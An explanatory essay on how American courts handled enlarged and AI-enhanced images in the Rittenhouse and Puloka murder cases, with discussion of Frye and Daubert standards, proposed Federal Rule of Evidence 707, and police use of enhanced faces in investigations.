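Police can decide for themselves which pictures to publish or search with, but a lawyer needs a judge's permission to show one to a jury, and the other side can question whoever made it. Lawyers in two American murder cases argued over pictures with added pixels. In the Rittenhouse case in Wisconsin in 2021, the dispute was over ordinary enlargement, which one lawyer called artificial intelligence. In the Puloka case in Washington State in 2024, it was over video enhanced with AI software.

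### The drone video in the Rittenhouse trial

On 25 August 2020, Kyle Rittenhouse, then 17, shot three men during unrest in Kenosha, Wisconsin. Two of them, Joseph Rosenbaum and Anthony Huber, died. Rittenhouse said he acted in self-defence. Prosecutors argued that he provoked the first encounter by pointing his rifle near Rosenbaum, who then chased him. If jurors believed this, his self-defence claim would be much weaker.

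The prosecutors' main evidence on this point was drone video filmed from roughly a block away. MPR News' *Day 2 of jury deliberation in the Rittenhouse trial* reports that a man who refused to give his name brought it to the prosecutors' office halfway through the trial. Rittenhouse is a small figure in the frame, and the key moment is hard to make out, according to WHYY's *Rittenhouse jury to resume after fresh mistrial request*. The lawyers argued over the video on three days.

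### Pinch-to-zoom on an iPad

On 10 November 2021, while cross-examining Rittenhouse, the prosecutor Thomas Binger wanted a detective to play the video on an iPad and enlarge part of it with two fingers. Mark Richards, for the defence, objected that iPads contain artificial intelligence and that the jury would see "Apple's iPad programming creating what it thinks is there". In CNN's transcript of the broadcast, *Prosecution Cross-Examines Kyle Rittenhouse In Homicide Trial* (2021), Richards says he is relying on what his expert told him and doesn't understand it all himself.

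Binger answered that zooming works like a magnifying glass and does not change the image at all. Both lawyers were wrong. Richards fairly described a generative model but offered no evidence that the iPad used one. Binger overlooked the new pixels that a screen must calculate to enlarge a picture. Mind Matters' *Rittenhouse Trial* (2021) more accurately explains that zooming changes the pixels but that the overall picture "stays honest". The CM Law Library Blog makes Binger's mistake when it says that nothing inherently additive happens.

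Judge Bruce Schroeder said he knew less about the subject than anyone in the room. He said he usually admits enhanced images and makes sure the jury knows how they were made. This time, he told the prosecutors to supply a witness to testify that the enlargement was reliable, because they were offering the exhibit. Thubron reports in *Kyle Rittenhouse defense claims Apple's 'AI' manipulates footage when using pinch-to-zoom* that the judge suggested finding an expert during a 20-minute recess.

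The prosecutors didn't produce one. They showed the video without zooming, on a large television connected to a Windows computer. When Binger asked Rittenhouse to confirm that his gun was raised, he replied, "I can't see it."

Putting the burden on the prosecutors was reasonable, since the side that offers an exhibit normally has to show that it is accurate. But 20 minutes was very little time to find an expert on a feature that most jurors had probably used. Binger also pointed out that the defence had shown cropped and enlarged pictures of its own, according to eDiscovery Today's *Judge Says No Pinch-to-Zoom of Images Without Expert Testimony*.

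The television didn't avoid interpolation altogether, because screens also resize pictures, as SWGDE notes. If a video of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels fills a 4K television, the equipment has to calculate three new pixels for every recorded one. The drone video didn't fill the screen in court, so the television may have needed fewer new pixels.

Grant Fredericks, a forensic video expert who wasn't involved in the trial, had a better objection than Richards did. He said nobody can exactly repeat a pinch-to-zoom gesture, according to FOX6 News' *Kyle Rittenhouse trial*. If Rittenhouse had appealed, the appeals judges might not have been able to see what the jury saw. A saved still, enlarged by a recorded amount, solves that problem, and the prosecutors offered one the next day.

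### The enlarged still

James Armstrong, an imaging specialist at the state crime laboratory, enlarged the part of the drone video that showed Rittenhouse. Prosecutors wanted to use the enlargement to rebut Rittenhouse's testimony that he hadn't pointed his gun at protesters just before the chase. Scott Bauer of the Associated Press reports that when the defence lawyer Corey Chirafisi questioned Armstrong, he agreed that the software added pixels and said he couldn't be certain of their colour. Chirafisi argued that any added colour distorted the original.

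In *Rittenhouse Trial Day 8*, the lawyer Andrew Branca writes that Armstrong also had no idea how the program chose the colours. Branca openly supported the defence, but he also reports testimony that helped the prosecution. Armstrong said that another qualified analyst had reviewed his work and that his laboratory was accredited.

The program did have a definite rule for choosing colours. According to Amped Software's *Amped FIVE Does Not Use AI and Implements Forensically Safe Algorithms* (2021), the case involved the company's program Amped FIVE, and the lawyers had questioned bicubic interpolation in particular. Along a single row of pixels, a common version of that method gives a new pixel midway between two others the value

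(−*a* + 9*b* + 9*c* − *d*) / 16,

where *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the four nearest recorded pixels in order. Suppose that three pixels show a pale road with a value of 200 and the fourth shows a dark rifle with a value of 40. The new pixel between the second and third is

(−200 + 1,800 + 1,800 − 40) / 16 = 210.

Chirafisi therefore had a point, because no recorded pixel had the value 210. The road next to the rifle becomes slightly too light, a faint halo that bicubic enlargement can produce. But the formula contains no information about what rifles look like, so it can't draw one where the recorded pixels show only road.

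David Forsyth, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, made the same point to the press, saying there was "no way" that enlarging a photo could create objects such as handguns. That is true of interpolation, the method in dispute, but not of generative models.

The more serious difficulty was how little detail the camera had recorded. If the drone captured 20 pixels per metre, for example, a rifle 85 cm long would cover 17 pixels, and a barrel 2 cm thick would be less than half a pixel wide, so each pixel would mix the barrel with the background. Enlargement turns such a row of pixels into a smooth streak, which a viewer may take for a barrel, a sleeve or a shadow. Branca thought the prosecutors' reading required Rittenhouse, who is right-handed, to be holding the rifle left-handed, and that Rittenhouse was more likely pointing it at the ground.

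According to Branca, Armstrong told a prosecutor that he had not compared the enlargement with the original. Amped Software recommends comparing the results of several interpolation methods with one another and with the original. If the streak had looked the same each time, this simple check would have strengthened Armstrong's evidence, because he could have told the jury that the streak didn't depend on the interpolation method.

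Schroeder looked at the still through a magnifying glass and watched the video several times. He admitted the still, let Chirafisi question Armstrong about the software in front of the jury, and left the jurors to decide how much weight to give the image. Although he had said he found the technology difficult, he correctly remarked that an accurate zoom on his phone wouldn't prove that the laboratory's program was accurate. According to Branca, Armstrong never told the jury what the picture showed, so the prosecutors had to argue that it showed a raised rifle.

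Fredericks thought that Armstrong had struggled to justify his method, while the defence's own video analyst had used similar software in a way that others could repeat exactly. Amped Software had published a blog post warning against using AI to enhance evidence. The company says that some readers took this to mean that Amped FIVE used AI, and that this misreading came up during the trial. It has a commercial interest in denying that Amped FIVE uses AI, as it does, but bicubic interpolation is a standard method that needs no AI.

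### The smaller copy

The third dispute began on 17 November, while the jury was deliberating. The jurors asked to watch some of the videos again, and the defence objected to the drone video. Defence lawyers had discovered that the prosecutors' copy was 11.2 megabytes and theirs only 3.6. They asked for a mistrial without prejudice, which would have allowed a second trial. Chirafisi said the defence would have handled the case somewhat differently with the better copy.

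The prosecutors said the file must have shrunk in transfer without their knowledge, and that the jury had seen the best version. Schroeder said he had "qualms" about the video but let the jurors watch it again. He put off ruling on the mistrial request, which would matter only if they found Rittenhouse guilty. They acquitted Rittenhouse on all charges on 19 November, so Schroeder never had to decide the request.

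This complaint had a sounder technical basis than the objection to the iPad because heavy compression, unlike interpolation, permanently discards recorded detail. The file sizes alone don't show how much detail the defence's copy lost, because some compression methods store the same picture in smaller files than others. Ion Meyn, a law professor, told reporters that the defence would have had to show that the poorer copy had hurt Rittenhouse.

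The two offices could have compared the files' *hashes* in seconds on the day of the transfer, and the defence would then have known before testimony ended that it had a different file. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code.

The jurors may have seen no raised rifle in the enlarged still, or seen one and still accepted that Rittenhouse acted in self-defence, so we can't infer from the acquittal what they saw.

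### AI-enhanced video in Washington v. Puloka

In September 2021, a fight outside a sports bar in Des Moines, Washington, ended in gunfire that killed three people and wounded two. The state charged Joshua Puloka with three counts of murder. He said he was trying to calm an argument, fired in self-defence and hit bystanders by accident. An onlooker filmed about ten seconds of the incident on an iPhone. ZDNET's *US judge bars using AI-enhanced video in a murder trial* reports that the video had appeared on Snapchat. The footage was blurry and low-resolution.

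Puloka's lawyers hired Brian Racherbaeumer, a videographer with no forensic training. He processed the video with Topaz Video AI, whose maker advises against forensic use, and then with Adobe Premiere Pro, a standard editing program. Racherbaeumer testified that the AI program could "intelligently scale up the video" and add sharpness, definition and smoother edges. Under questioning, he said he didn't know what videos its developers had trained it on, or whether it used generative AI. He agreed that its algorithms were "opaque and proprietary", according to Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*.

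The state called Fredericks, who had supported the defence's objections in the Rittenhouse case. He testified that the program had added information, removed other information and changed shapes and colours. Resch reports in *When AI Invents the Pixels* that Fredericks estimated the enhanced video had about 16 times as many pixels as the original.

The figure of 16 means that the program calculated about 15 of every 16 pixels. Bicubic interpolation would have calculated just as many if it had enlarged the video by the same amount. The important difference is that the AI program based the pixels' values partly on other people's videos.

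### The Frye and Daubert tests

American courts use two main tests for scientific evidence. The older one, from the 1923 federal appeals court decision *Frye v. United States*, requires the side offering a new technique to show that the relevant scientific community generally accepts it. Federal courts and most states now follow the 1993 Supreme Court decision *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, which treats general acceptance as only one consideration. The judge also asks whether anyone has tested the method, how often it goes wrong, whether other experts have reviewed it, and whether there are standards for using it.

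Washington's courts still apply *Frye*, so admissibility depended largely on which community's acceptance counted. Puloka's lawyers argued that video producers generally accepted the AI program, according to Quimbee's *State v. Puloka*. On 29 March 2024, Judge McCullough ruled that the relevant community was forensic video analysts. He found that they had not peer-reviewed the program, could not reproduce its results and did not generally accept it. The defence had cited no appeal court decision or publication approving AI-enhanced video as trial evidence.

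McCullough also excluded the video under Washington's ordinary rules of evidence. Rule 702 requires expert evidence to be reliable and helpful. Rule 403 lets a judge exclude evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value. He wrote that the video used opaque methods to represent "what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown", and he feared a "trial within a trial" about how the program worked. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* adds that he accepted Fredericks' evidence that the program had "created false image detail".

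His choice of community was sound, because a forensic analyst needs to know what was in front of the camera, while a film editor can be satisfied with a picture that is sharp but wrong. But the choice also made things harder for the defence, because many forensic analysts work for the police, and Fredericks relied partly on warnings from SWGDE, whose members represent law enforcement agencies. Such a group might be slow to accept a method that mainly helped defendants. There is no sign that this happened here, and Fredericks' comments on the Rittenhouse trial suggest that he didn't simply favour prosecutors.

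Doubts about reproducibility are a weaker reason to exclude enhanced video than they may appear. The same computer can often produce the same video again if an analyst records the program's version and settings, and any random starting noise, though that wouldn't make the video accurate.

### Did the ruling deprive Puloka of useful evidence?

Both sides used the original video at the trial, according to KING 5's *Judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video*. The jury convicted Puloka in May 2024, and on 21 June he received a life sentence without parole. When Resch wrote, no appeal court had overturned the ruling on the video.

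The data processing inequality implies that the enhanced video couldn't contain more information about the shooting than the original. But jurors can miss things in a ten-second clip of a fight, and a steadier, brighter or larger version might have helped them notice something the phone had recorded. Excluding such a version could hurt an innocent defendant.

The ruling didn't prevent the defence from using ordinary methods. An analyst could have slowed the video, brightened it, enlarged it with bicubic interpolation and explained each step. Puloka lost only what the AI program could add to those methods. Some of that may have been a real gain in clarity and some was invented, but nobody at the hearing could say which was which.

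This problem was worse because Puloka needed the video to show what he and the others were doing with their hands, and in what order. These small, fast details blur badly and leave the most for the software to fill in.

The rule also protects defendants when prosecutors offer enhanced video. Resch wrote his article to help defence lawyers challenge such video, and he recommends arguing that an AI-enhanced video is not a duplicate. Under Federal Rule 1001(e), a duplicate must accurately reproduce the original. If the enhanced version doesn't, it can't be admitted merely as a duplicate, and the prosecutor has to justify it another way, such as by calling an expert who can show that the method is reliable.

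Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* suggests that a judge might decide differently if there were no usable original and a witness could explain the program better. A good explanation should count in favour of admission, but the lack of an original is a poor reason to admit an enhanced version, because nobody could check that version for invented detail.

### Would validation studies change the result?

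Newman (2024), in *Court Excludes AI-Enhanced Videos from Trial Evidence*, reports that leaders of the American Bar Association's litigation section supported the *Puloka* ruling but expected that courts might eventually accept AI enhancement tools. Before courts could do so, someone would have to test the tools on the questions that juries decide. Tests with face recognition software measure whether a face still matches the right person, but they can't show whether an enhanced video accurately depicts the movements in a fight.

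Researchers could stage fights with actors and film each one with both a good camera and a poor phone camera. They would enhance all the phone videos with the same version of the AI program. One group of viewers would watch the original phone videos, a second would watch bicubic enlargements, and a third would watch the AI versions. All three groups would answer the same questions, such as who reached into a pocket first and whether he took out a phone or a gun, and the researchers would check the answers against the good camera's footage.

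Such a test would have to be fairly large. Suppose the program invented an object in 1% of scenes. The probability of seeing no such error in 300 scenes would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

Even if the program made no errors in 300 scenes, researchers could only say, with about 95% confidence, that its error rate was below roughly 1%. The result would apply only to similar footage, and a new version of the program would need another test.

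A good result would carry the most weight in a *Daubert* court, where the judge asks about error rates directly. In a *Frye* court, forensic analysts would also have to read and accept the study, which could take years. A bad result would help too, because lawyers could cite measured errors instead of arguing about opacity.

In 2016, King County Superior Court, which later heard *Puloka*, considered a challenge to TrueAllele, a proprietary program for interpreting DNA mixtures. The defence wanted the court to exclude the results and order disclosure of the source code. Over about ten weeks, the judge heard seven experts and reviewed 88 exhibits. Puloka's lawyers had one videographer, who couldn't explain how his program worked. They would have had a much stronger case with a machine-learning expert and a published test.

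### Later rulings

When Resch wrote, no published American decision had approved AI-enhanced video as trial evidence. This is limited support for a general rule, since few lawyers seem to have asked for such a decision, and one trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts. Several later video cases have attracted attention, but they concerned other problems.

In September 2025, Judge Kolakowski in California ended a civil case because the plaintiffs had submitted deepfakes, fabricated recordings made with AI. One video supposedly came from an iPhone 6 Plus, but Apple's AI features need a much newer phone. She was suspicious of other exhibits too, but said she did not have the time, funding or technical expertise to analyse them, according to eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025). A judge in her position could hardly check an enhanced face for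 fabricated detail without an expert.

New York's highest court voted 4–3 on 17 February 2026 to exclude home camera videos from a child abuse case, according to Mondaq's *New York Court Of Appeals Gives Lawyers Powerful Arguments*. A hacker had taken the videos from the family's camera, and the majority found that nobody had properly established their accuracy. The dissenting judges warned that the ruling could keep out important evidence, particularly in child abuse cases. The same concern could arise with footage like the Kenosha drone video, which came from an unnamed man, although other recordings of the same events might confirm it.

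An Arizona court threw out a sentence after a dead man's family used AI to create a video in which he appeared to speak, according to CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*. Nobody could have mistaken that video for a recording made after his death. An enhanced suspect photo is harder to judge because it starts from a real recording and may still look like one.

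### Proposed Rule 707

Federal judges have considered proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, which would cover machine-generated evidence, including AI output, that a lawyer offers without an expert witness. The evidence would have to meet the reliability standards of Rule 702 if the same conclusion from a human witness would have to. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* explains that the aim is to stop lawyers from avoiding those standards by leaving out the expert.

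The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft, with the Department of Justice dissenting. The public could comment until 16 February 2026. The committee's *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments.

Many of those comments were critical. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, feared that the rule would subject routine evidence such as surveillance footage to stricter tests. The Department of Justice wrote that existing rules were enough. Other critics worried that only wealthy parties could afford the experts. The rule also had support. Steptoe's *AI In The Courtroom* (2026) argued that it would show defendants what they had to prove to get AI evidence admitted. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reported that some litigators warned that judges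 were already accepting such evidence at face value.

In June 2026, the committee that oversees all federal court rules sent the draft back for further study. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports plans for a small conference on it in the autumn. By October 2026, the law professor Jeffrey Bellin had written that the proposal "did not survive" public comment, in an abstract quoted in Solum's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). Work on the subject continues, but no such rule is in force.

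Rule 707 wouldn't have changed the result in *Puloka*, because the case was in a state court and the defence offered its video through an expert. The rule would matter more if a lawyer in a federal court played an AI-enhanced video without calling anyone who could explain it.

Even then, lawyers could argue about whether the rule applied. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, has suggested replacing "machine-generated evidence" with "computer-generated conclusions". Her wording probably wouldn't cover a bicubic enlargement, because enlarging a picture this way involves no conclusion about what is in it. A restored face is harder to classify because it looks like a photo, even though each invented detail, such as an eyelid, is in effect a conclusion about what the person probably looked like.

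Bellin thinks existing rules deal adequately with experts and forgeries. He sees a gap for ordinary witnesses, because no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. An officer might also testify that he recognised the defendant after software "cleared up" the photo. The defence could object on other grounds, but only if it knew the officer had looked at an invented face.

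### What a ruling shows about the software

Schroeder admitted a bicubic enlargement while saying that he didn't understand how the software had produced it, so his ruling isn't evidence that bicubic interpolation works. The evidence for that is the formula, which anyone can check. McCullough's ruling doesn't establish how accurate the AI program was either. He decided that the defence hadn't shown the program to be reliable, which would have been true even if every detail in the video had been correct.

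Hearings can still produce useful facts, because witnesses under oath have to answer questions that a software company could ignore. Questioning in *Rittenhouse* revealed that an experienced analyst hadn't compared his enlargement with the original, and in *Puloka* that a man who sold his services as an enhancement expert couldn't say whether his program used generative AI. We learn from this what the users knew, but not how often the software is wrong.

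### Pictures that the jury never sees

Rules of admissibility govern what a jury sees, so they don't stop a detective from sharpening a face, searching a database with it and using only the name that comes back. Prosecutors may then build the case on other evidence and never offer the picture in court. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told KING 5 after the *Puloka* ruling that people should be concerned about AI in investigations as well as in trials.

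Suppose the police in the earlier robbery example search with an enhanced face, and the search leads them to one of the 64 men who fit the blurred photo. The probability that he is the robber is 1 in 64. They put him in a lineup, where the witness picks him. Suppose the witness would pick the real robber 60% of the time and an innocent lookalike 30% of the time. The identification doubles the odds from 1 to 63 to 2 to 63, and the probability that they have the right man is

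2 / (2 + 63) ≈ 3%.

The percentages are invented, but the mistake they illustrate is a real danger. The jury might hear only that a witness picked the defendant from a lineup, which sounds like strong evidence, and not that software had first selected him because he resembled a partly invented face. His resemblance to the robber also makes a mistaken identification more likely, so the witness isn't a fully independent check on the search.

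Other safeguards are weaker at this stage. Police need only probable cause for an arrest. The Federal Rules of Evidence, except those on privilege, don't apply when a judge decides whether to issue a warrant. Most American convictions come from guilty pleas, so in most cases no judge holds a hearing like the one in *Puloka*.

A defence lawyer can challenge the picture only after learning that it exists. When prosecutors disclose enhanced video, Resch advises defence lawyers to ask for the original files and a full record of the processing. They would need the same material when police used the picture only to find a suspect. Police could make this easier by attaching the original and enhanced photos to any warrant application that relies on the search, with a plain statement that software may have invented parts of the face. The judge could then ask about other evidence before anyone is arrested.
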